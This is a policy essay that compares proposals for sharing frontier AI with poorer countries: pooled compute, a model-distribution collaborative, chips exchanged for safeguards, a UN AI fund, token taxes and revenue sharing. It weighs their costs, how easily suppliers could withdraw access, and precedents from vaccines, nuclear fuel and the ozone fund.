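Poorer countries currently get frontier AI on whatever terms companies and their governments choose to offer. Researchers and UN officials have proposed firmer arrangements. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues sort these into sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to models, and the money AI earns. By early December 2026 governments had not set up any of the large schemes, so the best evidence on how they might work comes from earlier technologies.

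In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a moral argument for sharing, that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in inventing it. One of their examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Another is the modern seat belt, which a Volvo engineer invented in 1959. Volvo let every other carmaker use the patent for free.

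A carmaker needed little more than Volvo's permission, because a seat belt is easy to make, but permission achieves less with a frontier model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that most uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing human rights, and they leave open which institutions should deliver the benefits. Someone who fully agrees with them still has to work out who should hand over what, and most of the earlier negotiations stalled on that question.

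The practical questions are much the same for every proposal. Does the private owner gain by taking part? Can the supplier withdraw the benefit later? Who pays? Can the recipients use what they get? Does the scheme spread dangerous abilities? What do the recipients offer in return?

### How AI differs from earlier technologies

| Technology | What the supplier must do for a new recipient | What the recipient keeps if the supplier withdraws |
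|---|---|---|
| HIV drug | Give permission; a competent chemist can usually do the rest | The ability to make the pill, though perhaps not the right |
| mRNA vaccine production | Give permission and send experienced staff | A trained workforce and a factory |
| Reactor fuel | Make and ship new fuel every year or two | A reactor that runs until its next refuelling |
| Refrigerator factory without CFCs | Provide equipment and training once | A working factory |
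| Open-weight model | Nothing, after publishing the file | A working model that gradually falls behind |
| Hosted model | Spend some computing power on every answer | Nothing |

A company can open a hosted model to a new country in a day, while COVAX took almost three years to deliver its vaccines. But the company can also cut off access overnight, whereas a vaccine supplier could not take back a delivered dose. Reactor fuel is the closest match among the older technologies, though a country cut off by its fuel supplier usually has months to look for another.

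AI also changes much faster. A factory that stopped using CFCs in 1995 could still make good refrigerators ten years later, so one grant was enough. A country that received the best AI model of early 2025 would already want a newer one. Any scheme to keep countries near the frontier therefore has to pay, or persuade owners to share, year after year.

Unlike a refrigerant, which does one job, an AI model has many uses, and some may be harmful. A model that drafts a hospital's letters may also help someone attack the hospital's computers. Uranium enrichment also has both peaceful and harmful uses, but most countries can manage without an enrichment plant, while few governments will be content to go without AI.

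### Shared computing power

Dennis and colleagues describe two main ways to share compute. Governments could pay for a common pool of chips, as European governments do for CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and grant time to users who meet agreed criteria. Alternatively, a fund could pay part of the bill when developers in poorer countries rent chips from a cloud company. A university training its own speech model might rent bare machines, while a ministry that only wants an application would do better with machines that come with ready-made tools.

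The United States, Britain and the European Union already provide public computing power, but mostly for their own researchers. CERN is an imperfect model for extending this to poorer countries. Its members pay because their own physicists use the machines, but the countries paying for a shared AI pool would mostly not be the ones using it. The money would have to come from aid budgets that also fund vaccines and roads. The equipment would also age faster, since CERN has used its main accelerator since 2008 and chips that old would be useless for frontier AI work.

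Cloud companies would gain from subsidised rentals, because the fund would be a paying customer. Supplier governments have less to gain. Dennis and colleagues think that directly buying chips for other states will often go against the interests of the leading AI countries, which want to accumulate chips and control who gets them. The supplier or its government can also end a rental whenever it chooses. Chips in a publicly owned data centre in Nairobi would be safer, though American rules might still limit which customers the centre could serve.

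The security risk is modest as long as the pool is small. Its managers could see who was using thousands of chips at once and ask why. At first, recipients could offer little in return beyond local-language data and the prospect of becoming ordinary customers later.

A cheaper option would be a hub, modelled on the UN's climate technology centre, that paid experts to help governments that applied. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes a broader, UN-anchored plan that links regional hubs and shared compute to a voluntary trust fund. The climate centre also relies on voluntary contributions and has been short of money.

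Unlike the climate centre, the hub could produce working technology on a small budget. When the climate centre spends $250,000 on a geothermal study, the country still needs a drilling rig. With the same budget, an expert could adapt an open-weight model to give farming advice suited to a country, test it with local speakers and leave a tool that people can use. The hub would need to choose such projects deliberately, because it could just as easily spend the money on national AI strategies that are never carried out.

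Somebody also has to maintain the model after the expert goes home. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and 2024 figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries used the internet. Training programmes may therefore prepare people for jobs abroad. More trainees might stay if the hub paid for posts at local universities as well as for courses, but donors seldom like paying salaries that continue after a pilot project ends.

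### What a billion dollars would buy

In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries use AI (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Suppose the fund spent a third of this, $1 billion, on renting H100s, the standard chip in earlier comparisons. How much computing power that would buy depends on the following assumptions.

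| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Budget for renting chips | $1 billion |
| Rent for one H100 | $2.50 an hour |
| Useful speed in training | 4 × 10^14 operations a second |
| Output of a chip serving a 32-billion-parameter model to many users | 1,000 tokens a second |
| Share of the time that the chips are busy serving users | Half |
| Length of an answer | 500 tokens |

The rent is a round figure within the $2 to $3 range that specialist cloud companies commonly charged in 2025, and a fund would need a current quote. If the price doubled, all the results below would halve.

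The money would buy 400 million chip-hours. Used for training:

400 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 operations

The fund could do this by renting about 140,000 H100s for four months. Training would use nearly six times the computation at which the Diffusion Framework controlled the weights of closed models. But OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough to do the same training in about ten days. The fund would have no money left to run the model, and the calculation leaves out researchers' salaries and failed experiments.

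The same budget would go much further if it were used to answer questions with an existing open-weight model. It would keep about 11,400 chips running for four years and produce roughly a billion answers a day, or ten a day for each of 100 million people. This assumes short answers. An AI agent that used a million tokens on one task would use as many tokens as 2,000 such answers.

The fund might prefer to own its chips. At $30,000 per chip, a common price in 2023 and 2024, plus another $30,000 per chip for servers, buildings and electricity, $1 billion would buy about 16,700 chips. That is almost 50% more than the fund could rent for four years. But if the computing power that a dollar buys rises by 30% a year, as it plausibly could, $1 billion would buy nearly three times as much computing power by the end of the fourth year.

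The fund's computing capacity would fall behind that of the leading companies much sooner. Its 16,700 chips equal about 1% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had grown more than ninefold in the previous two years, and two more years at that pace would reduce that figure to about 0.1%. A fund of this size could give many people a useful model but could not keep even one country at the frontier of training.

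### A collaborative to distribute frontier models

Sharing finished models avoids most of that expense. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would bring advanced AI to societies the market serves badly. The Collaborative might develop models itself or distribute other developers' models. The paper compares it with Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and with the IAEA's fuel bank.

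Under the Gavi model, the Collaborative would negotiate a low price for many countries at once, and donors would pay part of the bill. Companies could gain from this for the same reason drug companies gain from licensing HIV medicines through the Medicines Patent Pool. Full-price sales in Malawi bring in very little, so a discount there costs a company hardly anything. But someone in Germany can use a cheap Malawian account over the internet far more easily than a German pharmacy can import Malawian pills, so companies would probably insist on identity checks.

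*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might share and ask for in exchange, lists ways to limit the risk of distributing models. A supplier could offer a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old. It could also filter answers, monitor use, slow the service or keep the power to cut it off. These measures all protect the supplier, but most make the service less valuable to a country worried about dependence.

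The main conflict in any plan to share access is that a supplier who can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital. Hosted models are the safer way to share dangerous abilities because the owner can block a misuse on the day it is discovered. But they are also the form of access that recipients can lose most quickly, as Fable 5's customers found in June 2026.

The fuel bank suggests a partial solution. A neutral host could hold the weights of a fairly recent model and run it for any country that had lost its supplier for political reasons. One advantage over a uranium store is that the weights would not run out, so one copy could serve any number of countries. But the host would need enough chips to run the model at short notice, and it would be an obvious target for thieves. Developers would also be much more likely to deposit an old model than their best one.

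*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls for the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. These guarantees would be hard to enforce. The United States, a G7 member, ordered the June shutdown and, decades earlier, stopped supplying the fuel it had promised to India's Tarapur power station. A contract could still require notice or compensation, which would help in commercial disputes, but governments rarely give up the right to act on national security.

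Some buyers want the power to shut off models themselves. At the Bridgetown summit in November, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should be able to cut off a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is a more modest demand than guaranteed supply, since a country can block a service within its borders without the owner's help. It would be harder to stop an agent running abroad from attacking a Barbadian bank, the danger her interviewer had raised.

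### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Other proposals offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* attributes one of these, "Chips for Peace", to Cullen O'Keefe. Under this proposal, a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and agree not to spread harmful capabilities. Members would share benefits with one another to offset the burden of regulation.

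Belfield (2024) proposes a stricter version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would promote access to AI and also check that each country properly regulated its frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip an identity number, then add records of who held each chip and random audits. Later, features built into the chips might help inspectors.

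An auditor could check for undeclared training runs by sending a mathematical problem to randomly chosen chips without warning and timing their replies. A late reply suggests that a chip may be busy with such a run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is calculating, so the owner's secrets are fairly safe.

Belfield gives a good reason to think supplier countries could enforce such rules. The goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He assumes frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of chips, and accepts that the idea loses much of its appeal if better methods or training spread over many small sites make that untrue. China's progress with fewer chips already weakens the assumption somewhat.

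The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker on what inspectors can count. Inspectors can check whether a kilogram of plutonium is missing from a store. They can also count chips, but the same chips can run a tax office or a cyberattack, and someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. The agency could therefore watch for large secret training runs much more easily than for misuse.

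The exchange also differs from the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which even a fairly small country could give up something that worried its neighbours. Malawi cannot train a frontier model, so its promise not to train a dangerous one has no value to the United States. It could instead offer to keep chips on its territory away from forbidden customers, which supplier governments care about. Countries such as India or the Emirates have more to give up and would want far more than cheap chips in return.

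*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A country that abandons its own frontier programme may also want a say in how the supplier uses its most advanced models, because otherwise it would be at the supplier's mercy. The essay suggests building trust through small, reversible steps, outside inspection, and penalties agreed in advance. It does not solve the problem, which it acknowledges, that a country with sufficiently advanced AI might eventually be able to break its promises with few consequences.

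Chip makers would lose sales in countries without a certificate, but they might welcome clear rules because the American ones have changed repeatedly since 2022. Importing countries would pay for the inspections, at least indirectly. Their greatest risk is that the agreement copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty too closely and makes certification a condition for buying chips without giving certified countries a right to buy them. A country could then pass every inspection and still be refused, which is what the argument over Article IV has been about for half a century. The agreement would need to require suppliers to sell to certified countries unless they can give specified reasons for refusing, and supplier governments would resist that requirement.

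### A United Nations fund for AI

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a global fund in 2024 "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out how Secretary-General António Guterres thinks it could work. The paper ranks countries in five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and hardly any AI specialists to those that develop the leading models. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on the bottom tier, aiming to move a group of countries up a tier within two to four years.

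The fund would give these countries basic computing power, data, training, the ability to reuse existing models, and help with a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. It does not aim to help any recipient train a frontier model. A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would run the fund, independent experts would assess proposals, and some payments would depend on results.

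Private companies could sell equipment and services to the fund, so they have some reason to support it. The supplier cannot take back training or a data set, and basic skills add little danger. By these standards the fund is one of the safest proposals, but its weakness is that nobody has to pay into it. UN India's *India AI Impact Summit* quotes Guterres as saying in February that $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. In late November allAfrica still described the fund as his proposal, and he leaves office at the end of December.

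The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. Even the full $3 billion, divided equally, would give each of them about $33 million, or $8 million a year over four years. That could make a real difference in a country as small as Tuvalu but would have little effect in one as large as Ethiopia.

Besides ordinary donations, the UN report suggests that technology platforms could voluntarily give between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. If participating platforms handled $1 trillion a year in such transactions, this would raise $100 million to $500 million. The report cites Unitaid, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, largely through a charge on airline tickets. But governments such as France's made airlines collect that charge, so Unitaid's success is weak evidence of what companies will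 give when they have a choice.

Another proposal is to copy the bonds that finance vaccines. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for ten to twenty years, and the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, so the money is available at once. The United Nations thinks this could suit data centres. It would suit their buildings and power lines, but donors could still be paying in 2046 for chips that were obsolete by 2031. Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if it invested an equivalent sum in AI, but a government might then end up spending money to remove a debt it could not have repaid anyway.

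The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund is the obvious precedent for an AI fund, but its donors needed the recipients to stop using CFCs. Donors to an AI fund might gain safer systems abroad and some future customers, but those benefits are less definite and much harder to quantify in a budget.

Voluntary contributions can still be substantial. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN report takes as a model, has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. It could report how many people were receiving treatment, and donors could see that many of them would die without that treatment. An AI fund would need results that are as clear. Few finance ministers will be persuaded by a result such as "moved up a tier", but more might be persuaded if the fund had halved the time that clinics take to identify tuberculosis.

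### Sharing revenue

AI companies could also share their profits directly. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, they would promise to give away part of any profits large enough to be a notable share of the world economy. The promise is easy to sign because it costs a company nothing today and might improve its reputation. But a ministry that needs money now would get none until a company earned such profits, and a company that rich might be difficult to hold to its word.

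*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues that AI researchers should prioritize studying a tax on AI use. A token tax would add a percentage to the price of the tokens a customer buys. The country where the customer uses the model would receive the money, even if the AI company and its computers were elsewhere. Only final customers would pay, so a business buying AI to build its own product would not.

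Suppose people in Kenya spend $50 million a year on hosted AI as final customers. A 10% tax would bring the Kenyan government up to $5 million a year without relying on a donor or an international committee. However, if the companies raised their prices by the full amount of the tax, it would only move money from Kenyan users to the Kenyan treasury. That may be worthwhile, but it would not give Kenya a share of the companies' profits. Irwin and colleagues accept that economists need to work out how much of the cost companies would pass on.

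The paper suggests that cloud companies collect the tax, because a model's developer could misreport how many tokens it sold. If outside checks on the count failed, officials would charge a standard rate based on average use. If that also failed, auditors would inspect the system itself. Kenya has little power to make American cloud companies collect the tax. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not buy tokens from anyone, so there would be no sale to tax, and the paper lists this as an unsolved problem.

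They also discuss the danger that the leading AI countries would veto such taxes. Canada's experience suggests that this danger is serious. It dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Kenya would probably hold out for less time. But many countries, including Kenya, already charge value-added tax on digital services from abroad. A general sales tax that happens to cover AI may survive where a new tax aimed at a few American companies would not.

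The closest earlier cases are the royalty limits and profit rules of the 1970s, when governments also tried to keep a share of what foreign companies earned in their markets. Companies could respond by changing their transfer prices. A tax on sales is harder to avoid because it does not depend on the profit a company declares. Neither method helps anybody learn how to build or run a model unless the government spends the proceeds on teaching those skills.

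### What poorer countries can offer

Most of these schemes ask rich countries or companies to give something up. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) tries to make the exchange more balanced. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and considers what recipient countries must have in place before they can benefit.

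Negotiating security rules and assistance together makes sense. A supplier worried about misuse may share more if the recipient accepts security rules, and the recipient has a reason to accept them if it gets money and training. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined similar elements, but its drafters wrote exact duties for one side and vague ones for the other. The combination will help poorer countries only if the promises of money and technology are as specific as the promises about security.

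Wiaterek and Snoeij, who both contributed to the Oxford framework, had been more sceptical a few months earlier in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They observed that earlier efforts at benefit sharing had rarely reduced imbalances of power, and expected the same of AI as long as the United States and China set the terms. They suggested that India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, could use that position to demand more, and might ask for help with developing frontier systems as well as access to them.

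India could probably get better terms, because foreign AI companies badly want Indian users. But its position differs from that of China's railway ministry, which obtained train technology by controlling a huge order. The ministry was the only buyer, while hundreds of millions of Indians choose their own chatbots. To use their demand as leverage, the Indian government would have to threaten to block services they like. A good deal for India also wouldn't automatically extend to other countries, such as Nepal.

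Smaller countries could bargain as a bloc, as the Andean Pct did, but they would face the same problem: each member gains by offering investors slightly easier terms than its neighbours. Setting conditions on market access may work better when rich countries join in. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can sell in a market. The European Union could similarly require some benefit sharing, though it has shown more interest in safety.

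Information about attacks may be better to trade. If criminals try a new AI-assisted fraud on a bank in Lagos, banks in London want to know within hours. Nigeria could agree to report such attacks quickly in return for early access to defensive tools. This resembles the exchange of virus samples for vaccines, but the gains would be more even because the tools would immediately protect the country that sends the reports. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States already shares data on satellite collisions with other governments, including China's, because everyone loses when satellites collide. Defensive tools can also help attackers find weaknesses, so suppliers would still want to choose which organisations receive them.

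### Would markets do it anyway?

The strongest practical objection to all these schemes is that poorer countries may not need them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that benefit sharing could be redundant. Poorer countries have growing populations and incomes, so companies want to sell to them, and software spreads more easily than machinery. In most countries, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a capable chatbot, often for free. Open-weight models add a supply that nobody can cut off, and rival American and Chinese companies keep improving their products.

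The earlier record partly supports this objection, since seabed mining technology and cheap solar panels both reached the market without much help from the treaties. Negotiations on the technology code lasted more than a decade, and if an AI treaty took as long, the models listed in its annexes would be years out of use. A badly designed scheme could also do harm by tying a country to one supplier just as better alternatives appeared.

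But markets serve people who can pay and suppliers who expect a profit. A company has little reason to test its model in a language with 200,000 poor speakers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also found a wide gap between an open licence and real access. No AI system had yet received the official label "digital public good", which is given to open technology that serves development and meets certain safeguards. In the report's foreword, the rector of the United Nations University explains that a system can be legally open and still out of reach, because the data, computers and skills needed to run it are elsewhere.

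Part of the history of solar panels also supports the reply, since subsidies helped make the panels cheap and many poor households still needed a loan to buy one. Competition made HIV drugs cheap too, but foreign aid then paid for most of the pills in the poorest countries. In both cases the market lowered the price, and public money brought the product to people who still could not afford it.

The market's greatest weakness is that access can be cut off. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster in the global South, and there is no reason to doubt that Microsoft wants to sell it there. But no company can promise that its government will let it keep selling. Open-weight models protect against this only while developers keep releasing good ones.

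The objection is convincing against a fund that bought chatbot subscriptions for civil servants in Brazil, since such a fund would mostly pay for what the market already provides. It is not convincing against projects to collect speech in a small language, employ engineers at a national hospital or keep a reserve model ready for countries that lose their supplier, because companies have little reason to do these things on their own. These projects are also among the cheaper proposals, and none requires a company to give away its best model.
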